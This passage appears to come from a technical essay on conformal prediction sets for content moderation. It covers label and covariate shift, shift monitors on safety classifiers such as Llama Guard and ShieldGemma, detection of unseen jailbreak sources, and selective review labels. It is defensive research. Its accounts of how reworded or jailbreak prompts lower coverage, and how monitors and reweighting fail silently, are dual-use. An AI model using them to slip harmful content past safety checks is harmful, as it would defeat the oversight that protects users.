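Label shift breaks average coverage if both labels share one threshold. Suppose such a system covers 92 percent of safe texts and 52 percent of harmful ones. When 5 percent of texts are harmful, average coverage is 90 percent. If the harmful share rises to 20 percent, average coverage falls to 84 percent, even though the system treats each text as before.

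Separate thresholds for the two labels maintain coverage when only the proportions of safe and harmful texts change. The harmful texts that arrive still resemble those used to set the "harmful" threshold, however many there are, and the same is true of safe texts. If coverage is at least 90 percent for each label, it is at least 90 percent for any mixture of the two. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that separate thresholds produce larger sets when the classes overlap, which here means more texts are escalated.

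The reliability of automatic decisions still changes. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of the 10,000 texts were harmful, 50 of the 6,700 texts labelled only "safe" were harmful. If 20 percent were harmful, 200 of the 5,800 texts labelled only "safe" would be. The guarantee still holds, but readers see four times as many harmful texts. Deletions become more reliable, with 40 percent of them wrong instead of 76 percent.

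A platform can also change its policy, so that the same texts get different labels. Suppose it decides that mocking someone's accent is harmful, and 100 of the original 10,000 comments do this and score below 0.30. The score depends only on the text, so each of these comments still gets the single label "safe". The sets included "harmful" for 450 of 500 harmful comments under the old policy and include it for 450 of 600 under the new one, so coverage among harmful comments drops from 90 to 75 percent. Average coverage falls only to 89 percent, and the number of escalations does not change.

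### How new wording changes the sets

The table returns to the worked example with separate thresholds and follows 100 harmful texts as new wording lowers their scores by different amounts.

| Situation | Below 0.30: "safe" only | 0.30 to 0.55: both labels | Above 0.55: "harmful" only | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90% |
| Scores fall into the two-label range | 10 | 60 | 30 | 90% |
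| Scores fall further | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% |

If the scores fall only as far as the two-label range, coverage still holds, but reviewers see twice as many of the harmful texts. The 30 additional texts are no more borderline than before, since an insult spelled with symbols is still clearly an insult.

If 40 of the 100 harmful texts score below 0.30, all 40 go online without review, and coverage among harmful texts is 60 percent. Reviewers see fewer harmful texts than before the shift, so the drop in escalation could look like an improvement. If 30 of the other 60 texts were escalated, the escalation rate would be the same as before the shift but coverage would still be 60 percent, so a steady escalation rate is not evidence of safety.

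The overall escalation rate is even less informative, because most of the texts that reviewers see are safe. In the stream of 10,000 texts, reviewers get 1,900 safe texts and 150 harmful ones, so the rate is 20.5 percent. The rate would rise to 22 percent in the milder shift and fall to 20 percent in the more serious one. Ordinary daily variation could hide either change, even though the more serious shift raises the number of harmful texts published without review from 50 to 200.

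Rewording prompts can make a classifier much less accurate. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier that sorted prompts into 14 classes was right on 78.5 percent of plainly worded prompts and 59.1 percent of prompts rewritten to disguise the request.

Under a shift, coverage can also differ widely between classes. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) calibrated a 65-class image classifier on clip art and tested it on photographs, with a coverage target of 90 percent. With one shared threshold, average coverage was 98 percent, but coverage for the worst class was 19 percent. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class to 86 percent and increased the average set size from 1.6 to 3.3 labels. Separate thresholds did not help when they tested a classifier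 of human actions on recordings from a different sensor. Average coverage was about 50 percent, and coverage for the worst class was close to zero.

### Weighting the calibration texts

Covariate shift has a remedy that needs only unlabelled new texts. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration example x by w(x), its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old. Only the ratios between weights matter, so if coded slang has become three times as common relative to other comments, a calibration text in slang gets a weight of 3 and any other text a weight of 1.

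To find the threshold, the method sorts the nonconformity values as usual and adds up the weights, starting from the smallest value. It stops when the running total reaches a share 1 − α of all the weight, including that of the new text. Calibration text i therefore counts for

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

where x is the new text. If all weights are equal, each calibration text counts for 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction.

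Suppose 4 of the 19 harmful calibration texts in the worked example are in coded slang, and these 4 have the highest nonconformity values. If slang texts have weight 3 and the others weight 1, the total weight for a new slang text is 15 + 12 + 3 = 30. At an error level of 0.10, the running total must reach 27, which happens at the largest of the 19 values instead of the 18th, where the unweighted method stopped. If the largest value is 0.80, sets now include "harmful" for scores of 0.20 or more, rather than 0.30 or more, and more texts get both labels.

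The new text's own weight can also produce a two-label set. If it exceeds a share α of the total weight, the calibration texts' weights add up to less than 1 − α of the total, so the method includes every label. This happens to kinds of text that are common now but were very rare in the calibration set. Such a text goes to a reviewer because the platform has too little evidence about similar texts, even if its meaning is clear.

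With exactly correct weights, coverage is again at least 1 − α, provided that people would label any given text as before and that every kind of new text also occurred in the old traffic. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights, for example by training a second classifier to distinguish calibration texts from new ones. If this classifier gives a text a 0.75 probability of being new, the text's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3.

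Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, predicting a range of sound levels for each test case. They created a shift by drawing some kinds of test cases more often than others. Across 5,000 trials with a target of 90 percent, ordinary conformal ranges covered 82.2 percent of the shifted cases on average. The correct weights raised this to 90.8 percent, and estimated weights raised it to 91.0 percent.

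Weighting makes the calibration set less informative, because a few heavily weighted texts dominate it. This loss is commonly measured by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 19 texts in the example, it is 27²/51, or about 14. With fewer effective texts, coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

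When both labels share one threshold, Podkopaev and Ramdas correct for label shift by weighting each calibration text by how much more or less common its label has become. An operator can estimate that change from the classifier's output. Suppose the classifier flags 80 percent of harmful texts and 10 percent of safe ones. If those rates still hold and it now flags 24 percent of all texts, then 20 percent of all texts must be harmful, because 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. On simulated data and on wine ratings, weights estimated from unlabelled data brought coverage close to its target.

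They expect label shift to be easier to correct than covariate shift, because the correction needs only one ratio per label. But the estimate fails if the wording has changed as well. If new slang halved the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, the classifier would flag 16 percent of all texts, and the operator would estimate the harmful share at about 9 percent instead of 20. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also uses unlabelled data, but chooses the weights that minimise an upper limit on the loss of coverage.

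### What unlabelled texts cannot reveal

None of these methods can correct for a changed policy. Han and colleagues prove a general result about this by comparing two situations in which the incoming texts are identical but the labels differ. In the accent example, the old policy applies in one situation and the new policy in the other. A method that uses only the texts must return the same sets in both.

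To maintain coverage of harmful texts under the new policy, the method would have to add "harmful" to the sets of many comments that mock accents. Under the old policy, these additions would only create unnecessary two-label sets. Collecting more unlabelled texts would not help determine which policy applies, because the texts are the same under both.

This result is compatible with weighted conformal prediction, which assumes that the label of a given text has not changed. The operator cannot confirm that assumption from unlabelled texts, and has to justify it from knowledge of the platform. After a policy change, the operator knows that the assumption is false, so new labels are needed.

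### Detecting a shift in safety classifiers

An operator also has to notice that a shift has happened. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts: DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, with 86 million parameters each, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) and ShieldGemma (9 billion).

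The monitor compares the classifier's most recent scores, for example the last 100, with the first 100 in the stream. For every possible cut-off, it calculates the share of scores below the cut-off in each group and takes the largest difference. If 95 percent of the early scores but only 60 percent of the recent ones are below 0.2, the largest difference is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when this difference exceeds a limit based on streams without a shift.

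Each of Leong's test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one of five other kinds: harmful prompts that a language model had reworded, prompts in Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English), long texts with several turns, real jailbreak prompts (which try to get around a model's safety rules) from public collections, and prompts with machine-generated suffixes.

In 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8 percent, the monitor raised an alarm after the shift and raised none on a matching stream with no shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Across both window sizes, the average ranged from about 24 prompts for DeBERTa on jailbreak prompts to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream.

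The test was easier than moderation because the streams changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and the monitor could detect that increase even if the prompts' wording had no effect. If only 5 percent of a platform's texts are harmful, a change in their scores can alter the share of all scores below any cut-off by at most 5 percentage points. Two random samples of 100 scores often differ by more than that, so the monitor would probably miss the serious shift in the worked example.

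An alarm also does not mean that the classifier has become less accurate, since changes in harmless traffic can trigger one too. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including programming and creative writing, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. An operator would need to set the alarm limit using traffic as varied as the platform's own.

### When the weights collapse

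In Leong's design, a prompt goes to review unless its set contains exactly one label. After an alarm, the system switches to a version of weighted conformal prediction. It estimates the weights from the classifiers' embeddings, which represent each prompt as a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers, and keeps every weight between 0.1 and 10. Leong tested this step separately from the monitor. The table gives the coverage for reworded prompts, with a target of 90 percent.

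| Classifier | Before the shift | After the shift, unweighted | After the shift, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

Weighting helped only DeBERTa. For the other three, the model that estimated the weights perfectly distinguished the calibration prompts from the new ones. It gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1, and equal weights have the same effect as no weights. The system produces no error message when this happens, and the effective sample size is 300 out of 300, which an operator could mistake for evidence that the weighting is working.

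The original method would have made the failure obvious to the operator, because nearly every prompt would have gone to review. Leong fixed the weight of each new prompt at 1, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues calculate it the same way as the calibration weights. Under their method, a new prompt that looks nothing like the calibration set would get the maximum weight of 10. The 300 calibration prompts have a combined weight of 30, so the new prompt would make up a quarter of the total. That is more than the error level of 0.10, so the prompt would get both labels and go to review.

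Part of the problem is the length of the embeddings. With a few hundred prompts and hundreds of numbers for each, a model can find differences between any two groups. Leong split prompts from the same source into two groups at random and trained a model to distinguish them using Text-Moderation's embeddings. The model correctly sorted 94 percent of its training prompts but did about as well as chance on other prompts.

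Leong therefore reduced each embedding to 32 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the prompts vary most. On jailbreak prompts, this raised coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard, to 88.5 percent, and by 20.5 points for ShieldGemma, to 89.5 percent. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong did not measure the gain in coverage on the other shifts. Llama Guard's effective sample size was only about 20, so a few calibration prompts largely determined its threshold.

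The coverage figures are weak evidence about the effect of new wording, because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new prompts were all labeled harmful. As with the toxicity flag calibrated only on non-toxic comments, the threshold comes with no guarantee for harmful texts. Reweighting cannot fix this, because the calibration set has no harmful prompts to upweight. Some of the new prompts were also mislabeled. In a sample of them, about 14 to 20 percent were refusals from the model that was supposed to do the rewording, but they were still labeled harmful, so a set containing only "safe" would count as a mistake.

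Weighting raised DeBERTa's coverage on jailbreak prompts to 98.5 percent, higher than before the shift, but much of that gain could come from giving both labels to most prompts. Leong did not measure how large the sets were or how many prompts would go to review.

### Prompts from an unfamiliar source

A score monitor can raise an alarm when the mix of traffic changes, even if the calibration set covered everything in the new mix. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead look for jailbreak prompts that match no known source (a method of writing such prompts).

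For each new prompt, they calculate a conformal p-value (unrelated to the score p) against each known source. This p-value is roughly the share of that source's calibration prompts that are at least as unusual as the new prompt. If 4 of 99 are, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. A low p-value for one source is not enough for an alarm, because the prompt may come from another known source.

The method averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts and considers only the source that fits best. If even that source fits badly for three steps in a row, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream. Another version accumulates evidence over the whole stream.

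Qian and colleagues tested 330 configurations, each with one source held back as unknown. The version with a ten-prompt window detected the unknown source in 45.8 percent of streams, and the cumulative version detected it in 64.8 percent. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source, and each raised one in fewer than 1 percent of the streams that switched between known sources. Detection was much less likely when the unknown source resembled a known one.

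In a replay of recorded streams, adding each version to two existing guardrails stopped a further 7 to 10 percent of the attacks that had originally succeeded, assuming that escalation prevents the harmful answer. In streams with an unknown source, it escalated an additional 8 to 16 percent of prompts. The system escalates these prompts because of the stream they belong to, so reviewers would receive clear cases along with doubtful ones.

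## Updating the sets with labels from reviewers

A platform can use reviewers' labels to correct its thresholds. Unlike reweighting, this can work even after a policy change, when the same text should get a different label. The result depends on which texts the reviewers see.

### Adjusting the error level after each text

The basic method comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It computes thresholds from a working error level, αₜ, which usually starts at the chosen error level α. After each text, the system learns the true label and updates the working level:

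αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the prediction set left out the true label and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045, from 0.10 to 0.055, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so the level is stable when one set in ten leaves out the true label.

The worked example has 19 calibration texts for each label, and at a level of 0.10 each threshold is the 18th smallest value. One miss lowers the level to 0.055. The position is then 20 × 0.945 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so each threshold becomes the largest value. A second miss in a row lowers the level to 0.01. The position is then 20, but there are only 19 values, so the next text gets both labels whatever its score. It takes eight hits to bring the level back to 0.05, where the method can exclude a label again. The two misses therefore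 send eight texts in a row to reviewers, even if one is a friendly greeting.

Gibbs and Candès proved that this rule controls the long-run miss rate for any sequence of texts, with no assumption of exchangeability. After T texts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

The proof works because the working level cannot drift far. If it falls below 0, every set contains all the labels and cannot miss, so the level rises. If it goes above 1, every set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. Since the level reflects the running difference between the actual and expected number of misses, that difference cannot drift far either.

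With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 19/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 texts. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the level steadier but slower to respond. The limit is then 181/T, so reaching the same limit takes almost ten times as many texts.

In one test, they predicted vote totals for about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, going from east to west by time zone. With a fixed error level, coverage fell well below the 90 percent target when the time zone changed, but with the adaptive rule it stayed close to 90 percent throughout.

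The guarantee is an average over all texts, so the misses could still fall mainly on harmful ones. A platform could avoid this by keeping a separate working level for each label and updating the "harmful" level only after texts that turn out to be harmful. The same proof applies, but T then counts only harmful texts. If 5 percent of texts are harmful, a stream of 1,000 contains about 50, so the limit is 19/50, or 38 percentage points.

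### How the method restores coverage

With only two labels, enlarging a one-label set means including both labels and sending the text to a reviewer, so the adaptive method restores coverage by escalating more texts. If no sets are empty and 10 percent of all sets miss, the share of one-label sets times their error rate must equal 0.10, as in the earlier formula. In the earlier example, 60 percent of texts got one label and 16.7 percent of those labels were wrong. Suppose new slang raises the error rate among one-label sets to 50 percent. To keep coverage at 90 percent, no more than 20 percent of texts can get one label, and reviewers must take the other 80 percent. If a change made every one-label decision wrong, reviewers would have to take 90 percent. During a run of misses, the method can escalate every text.

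The method also corrects when the classifier improves. If the classifier makes almost no mistakes, hits keep raising the working level until about 10 percent of sets miss the correct label again. With two labels, most of those misses would be empty sets. If empty sets also go to reviewers, they will spend time on texts that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

### The mistakes that reviewers never see

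Gibbs and Candès designed their method for cases where the true label becomes known after every prediction. This happens with election results, but not in moderation. If reviewers label only escalated texts, nobody checks a threat whose prediction set contains only "safe", so the system never records the error.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit another crime only if it releases them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) examines decisions such as loans, where the lender sees the outcome only for applicants who score above a threshold. It calls learning from those cases alone a naive solution. In content moderation, reviewers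 label cases from the middle of the score range, so confident decisions at both ends go unchecked.

Labels from two-label cases would even push the adaptive method in the wrong direction. A two-label set always contains the true label, so every review counts as a hit. With the step size of 0.05, 20 such reviews raise the working level from 0.10 to 0.20, which narrows the band of scores that get both labels. The level keeps rising until the band closes and empty sets, which always miss, start to appear. It then stays near that point, so almost every text gets a single label and reviewers get almost no texts to review.

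Recalibrating from scratch on the reviewed texts has a similar effect. In the worked example, texts with scores from 0.30 to 0.55 get both labels. Harmful texts in that band have a nonconformity of at most 0.70, so a threshold calculated from them cannot exceed 0.70. If there are enough reviewed texts to set a threshold, the band can never extend below 0.30, where the missed harmful texts are. If scores are spread evenly across the band, recalibrating at an error level of 0.10 shrinks it to about 0.325 to 0.525, and repeating this shrinks it further.

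Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, calculate the range of possible miss rates when some cases are unlabelled. They study forecasts of quantities such as stock returns and shop sales, where some outcomes never become known. If a share π of outcomes is known and a share r of those are misses, the overall miss rate can be anywhere from πr to πr + (1 − π). They prove that the observed data cannot narrow this range without an assumption about why some outcomes are missing, because misses on cases with unknown outcomes "leave no trace".

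In the earlier stream of 10,000 texts, reviewers saw the 20.5 percent with two-label sets and found no misses. Judging from their labels alone, the overall miss rate could be anything from 0 to 79.5 percent, the rate if every automatic decision were wrong. The actual rate was 10 percent.

A common correction for a biased sample is to weight each reviewed text by the inverse of its chance of review. If texts of some kind have a one in four chance of review, each reviewed one counts as four. But texts with one-label sets are never reviewed, so weighting can't make up for their absence. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail with selective labels, even when the data include every relevant feature.

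Some systems get the opposite kind of feedback. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) studies a language model that either answers a question or says it doesn't know. Users rate the answers it gives with a thumbs up or down. A thumbs down shows that every confidence cut-off low enough to allow the answer would have led to the same mistake. The closest equivalents in moderation are appeals against deletions and reports of harmful posts. These concern automatic decisions, but they come only from people who choose to complain, whereas the method assumes that every answer is rated.

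### Asking for labels at random

Random review solves the selection problem because a text's chance of review no longer depends on its score. Tu and Giesecke show that their version of the adaptive method regains its long-run guarantee if every outcome has the same chance of becoming known, whether or not the set contained it, and if the widest sets miss the outcome rarely enough. But if only one text in 20 gets a label, reaching the same precision takes 20 times as many texts.

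Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study the situation moderators face, where the system sees the true label only when it abstains. Their method starts with a list of decision rules, each of which labels some texts and abstains on others. If the remaining rules all agree on a text, the system follows them. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability to get the label, and otherwise picks a label that one of the rules would give. Each time it gets a label, it permanently removes every rule that would have labeled that text incorrectly.

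With p at 0.05, the system would catch a faulty rule after about 20 of its mistakes, on average. Doubling p roughly halves the limit on mistakes but doubles the limit on extra abstentions. The benchmark is the best rule that never makes a mistake, which is a demanding standard for moderation. If reviewers disagree about some kind of comment, every rule that labels those comments will probably be eliminated, and all such comments will keep going to review.

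*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, by Skalse, Pona and colleagues, applies random label requests to prediction sets and allows a share of mistakes. For each text, the system either issues a prediction set or requests the true label, never both, so it never directly checks the sets it issues.

The system has a fixed list of thresholds between 0 and 1. With a threshold of m, a set contains every label whose probability is within m of the most probable label's. At 0 it contains only the most probable label, barring ties, and at 1 it contains all of them. With two labels, a threshold of 0.4 gives both labels to texts that score from 0.30 to 0.70. Each text goes through these steps:

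1. With a small probability ε, the system asks for the label and issues no set.
2. Otherwise, it draws a threshold at random, favouring those with the highest estimated rewards so far, and issues the resulting set.
3. After a request, it works out which thresholds would have produced a set containing the true label, and updates its estimates for all of them.

The reward for a threshold m is 0 if its set would have missed the true label and 1 − m(1 − β) if its set would have contained it. The operator chooses β, which controls how much the system favours small sets. With β at 0.90, the reward for a threshold of 0.4 is 0.96 when its set would have contained the true label, and the reward for a threshold of 1 is always 0.90. Because the system draws its threshold at random, the same text could get one label on one occasion and both on another.

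### Why random requests give unbiased estimates

The system keeps a running total for each threshold. It adds 1 for each text whose label it does not request. When it requests a label, it adds 1 − (1 − reward)/ε, so each labelled text also represents the texts without labels.

Suppose the system asks reviewers to label 5 percent of texts, and a threshold would miss the true label of a given text. If the system asks for that text's label, it adds 1 − 1/0.05 = −19 to the threshold's total. Otherwise, it adds 1. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−19) = 0, which is the reward for a miss. If the reward were 0.96 instead, the system would add 0.2 when it asks and 1 when it doesn't, which averages 0.96.

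This works equally well for a text that scores 0.02 and one that scores 0.45, because both have the same chance of a request. A single estimate can be far off, but the errors tend to cancel out over many texts.

The estimates lead to a guarantee on coverage. For K thresholds and T texts, Skalse and colleagues prove that

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln K) + 1) / ∛T

if the system asks for labels at a rate of 1/∛T and uses a matching learning rate. A threshold of 1 always earns β, so the best threshold on the list earns at least that much on average. The fraction in the formula limits how far the system's average reward can fall below the best threshold's. Since a miss earns nothing and a hit earns at most 1, coverage must be at least as high as the average reward. A request for a label counts as a miss in this calculation, because the system issues no set.

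For 32 thresholds and 8,584 texts, the fraction is (2 × 1.86 + 1)/20.5, or about 0.23, so with β at 0.90 the guaranteed coverage is only 67 percent. Halving the gap between β and the guaranteed coverage takes eight times as many texts. Reducing it to 5 percentage points would take about 843,000 texts, although reviewers would need to label only about 8,900 of them.

### The test on harmful prompts

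Skalse and colleagues tested the method on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for AI systems. They sorted the prompts into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for types of risk. Their classifier was a version of DistilBERT trained on 10,719 plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on reworded ones.

They then ran the method on a stream of 8,584 plain prompts and another of 6,404 adversarially reworded ones, ten times each in random order. The system required labels for about 4.9 percent of the plain prompts (roughly 420) and 5.4 percent of the reworded ones (roughly 345).

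Measured coverage was much higher than the guarantee. The table gives results for the reworded prompts with β at 0.75, alongside the coverage the formula guarantees.

| Number of thresholds | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 77.6% | 5.75 |
| 64 | 48% | 72.1% | 2.99 |

A longer list of thresholds let the system choose a threshold more precisely, which made the sets much smaller but reduced coverage somewhat. Among prompts for which the system did not request a label, about 76 percent of the sets contained the true label with 64 thresholds, compared with 82 percent with 8.

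They also compared their method with adaptive conformal inference, which received the label of every prompt and started with a calibration set of 2,141 plain prompts. They compared set sizes at similar levels of coverage because the two methods' parameters mean different things. The adaptive method produced smaller sets, but Skalse and colleagues found the difference surprisingly small, given that their method used only about one label in 20.

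This is good evidence that a few random labels can replace a full set of them. It is weaker evidence of how many texts reviewers would receive, because we can't tell from the average number of labels how many sets contained both "safe" and a type of risk.

Measured coverage is often higher than necessary, so Skalse and colleagues also offer a version that adjusts β. It divides the stream into periods and uses the random labels to estimate the coverage so far. If the target is 80 percent and the estimate is 85 percent, it sets β to 0.75 for the next period. In tests on images, the adjustment brought coverage closer to the target and made the sets smaller.

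The basic method needs each label immediately, but reviewers may take hours to answer. Skalse and colleagues handle a delay of up to n texts by running n copies of the method in rotation, which multiplies the gap in the guarantee by the cube root of n. A delay of up to eight texts would double the gap from 0.23 to 0.46, and a delay of up to 1,000 would increase it to 2.3, leaving no guarantee.

The theory also assumes that the stream is fixed in advance. It allows for an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm, but not for one who reacts to what the system does. A user who rewrites a blocked post until it gets through violates this assumption. The guarantees from Gangrade and colleagues and from Lee and colleagues allow for such reactions, but they limit the mistakes of a system that answers or abstains and do not cover prediction sets.

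### Reviewing a sample of one-label cases

A platform that wants to learn from its reviewers therefore also has to send them a random sample of the texts with one-label sets. In the stream of 10,000 texts, 7,950 had one-label sets, so a 5 percent sample would add about 400 reviews to the 2,050 escalations. Reviewers can check these texts after the system has acted on them, so the sample need not delay publication.

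The sample can reveal a shift that barely changes the escalation rate. In the earlier example of such a shift, new wording raised the number of harmful texts published without review from 50 to 200. A 5 percent sample would contain, on average, 2.5 of those texts before the shift and 10 after it. If the platform raised an alarm whenever reviewers found at least seven, the alarm would go off for about 1 percent of batches before the shift and 88 percent after it.

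The platform also has to weight the sampled texts when it estimates coverage or recalculates its thresholds. The table shows the 500 harmful texts in the stream after the shift and the average numbers for the sample.

| Prediction set | Harmful texts | Labelled by reviewers | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" only | 200 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Both labels | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
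| "Harmful" only | 200 | 10 | 20 | 200 |

Without weights, 110 of the 120 labelled texts have sets that contain "harmful", so the estimated coverage is 92 percent. With weights, the estimate is 300 out of 500, or 60 percent, which is correct.

Skalse and colleagues extend their method to sampling rates that vary by text, as long as every text has some chance of review, although they show that a uniform rate gives the best guarantee against the worst possible stream of texts. A platform might check 10 percent of the "safe" texts that score above 0.10 and 2 percent of those that score lower, weighting the checked texts by 10 and 50 respectively. Reviewers would then spend more of their time where mistakes are more likely. But a threat in unfamiliar slang that scores 0.02 would have only a 1 in 50 chance of review, and each such threat that reviewers found would change the estimate by 50 texts.

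## What theories of vagueness would make of a two-label set

In *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, Couso and Dubois (2014) call a set disjunctive if it lists possibilities of which only one is correct, and conjunctive if it lists things that all apply. Couso gave an example in a lecture for the BFA Society (2025). If all we know is that someone is Spanish, Portuguese or Italian, those three nationalities form a disjunctive set. The languages a person speaks form a conjunctive set.

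A two-label set is disjunctive. It means "safe or harmful", because conformal prediction assumes that each text has exactly one true label. By contrast, when annotators label a comment both "obscene" and "insult", the set is conjunctive, because both labels are meant to apply.

Learning that the person is not Italian shortens the disjunctive list of possible nationalities, while learning that they also speak Italian lengthens the conjunctive list of languages. With only two labels, a disjunctive set containing both is the least informative answer possible, whereas a conjunctive set containing both would describe the text as safe and harmful at once.

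If "safe" and "harmful" are the only options, "safe or harmful" is true of every text, so the useful information in a two-label set is that the method could not narrow the answer down. That is a fact about the classifier and the calibration data. Égré's *Vagueness* (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, contrasts "many", which is vague, with "two or four or six", which leaves a number uncertain but is exact about which numbers would make it true. Similarly, the "or" in a two-label set expresses uncertainty, while any vagueness comes from the words "safe" and "harmful", which are just as vague in a one-label set.

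### Six sources of borderline cases

In *An information-based discussion of borderline cases in categorization*, Dubois, Esteva and colleagues describe six situations that produce clear cases, clear non-cases and a group in between. The paper draws on fuzzy set theory, in which an item can partly belong to a set. The table gives a moderation example for each situation.

| Source of the middle group | Example | What would settle the case |
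|---|---|---|
| The property comes in degrees | A plan for four and a half hours of sleep a night | Nothing more about the plan; somebody has to draw a line |
| A boundary exists, but the judge does not know where | A moderator has not read the platform's limit on repeated posts | Reading the rule |
| The case lies close to a known boundary | Eleven posts in an hour, when the limit is ten | It is already settled, but the case is not typical |
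| Judges draw different boundaries | Half the moderators count all swearing as harmful | A shared rule |
| A fact about the case is missing | A request for help opening a lock | Finding out who is asking |
| The description is too coarse | A safe text and a harmful one get the same score | A better classifier |

Conformal prediction also sorts texts into two clear groups and a middle one, much like Russell's picture of a vague word. But the same three groups appear in all six situations, including some in which no word is vague, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the middle group is a penumbra.

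With a score-based method, a two-label set is closest to the last row. The method treats all texts with a score of 0.45 alike, so if some are safe and others harmful, no threshold can separate them. Most of the other situations can lead to the same result, because they also give the classifier similar texts with different labels. The method then computes its threshold without any information about why the labels are mixed.

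"Harmful" also belongs in the first row. Dubois and colleagues suggest testing whether a property comes in degrees by putting "very" in front of it. "Very harmful" makes sense, while "very single", as a marital status, does not. They also warn against confusing degrees of truth with degrees of uncertainty, and attribute part of the controversy about vagueness to people judging a proposal for one situation as if it were meant for another.

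### Epistemicism: a boundary nobody can find

Epistemicists hold that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. If a series of sleep plans goes from seven hours a night down to one in one-minute steps, they believe that one particular step turns a safe plan into a harmful one. On this view, every text has a true label, even a borderline one, and a two-label set accurately indicates that the label is unknown. Epistemicism fits the assumptions of conformal prediction better than the other theories do.

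According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Timothy Williamson explains our ignorance of the boundary by a margin for error. Someone can know that a five-hour plan is safe only if very similar plans are safe too. If a plan one minute shorter were harmful, they would be right only by luck. So nobody can know the labels of the plans right next to the boundary. The boundary depends on how a whole community uses the word, and Williamson compares finding it to forecasting the weather over the long term, because tiny events can change the outcome.

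The band of scores that get both labels resembles a margin for error in that both prevent a verdict where a small difference could reverse it. But the band's width depends on the error level and the classifier, so a developer can narrow it with more training data, better features or a higher error level, whereas no further study would reveal the boundary of "harmful".

Two-label sets can disappear while ignorance about borderline cases remains. Suppose a classifier learns from thousands of labelled sleep plans that most annotators switch from "safe" to "harmful" at 4 hours and 40 minutes. It could give almost every plan a single label that matches the majority's. On Williamson's view, the true boundary need not be where the majority switches, so predicting annotators' labels well would not establish which borderline plans are harmful.

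This also limits what an epistemicist can infer from coverage. Suppose the sets contain the annotators' label for 90 percent of texts, none are empty, and the annotators are right about all clear cases. If borderline texts with one-label sets make up 5 percent of all texts, the sets contain the true label for between 85 and 95 percent of texts, and nobody could find out the exact figure. Borderline texts with two-label sets do not add to this uncertainty, because their sets contain the true label wherever the boundary lies.

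Many philosophers find it incredible that everyday words have such exact boundaries. The encyclopedia reports Hartry Field's view that a rational man cannot fear that he has just passed the threshold into being old. Epistemicists reply with an argument about betting on the 360 one-minute steps between seven hours and one hour. If there is a change from safe to harmful, anyone who bets against each step being the boundary must lose one bet, so they should give each step a small probability of being the boundary. This argument shows how to reason about a hidden boundary, but it does little to persuade someone who denies that one of the bets must lose.

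### Supervaluationism: true however the word is made precise

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning that we could remedy by making a word more precise. On this theory, known as supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words completely precise, and false if it is false on all of them. Otherwise, it is neither.

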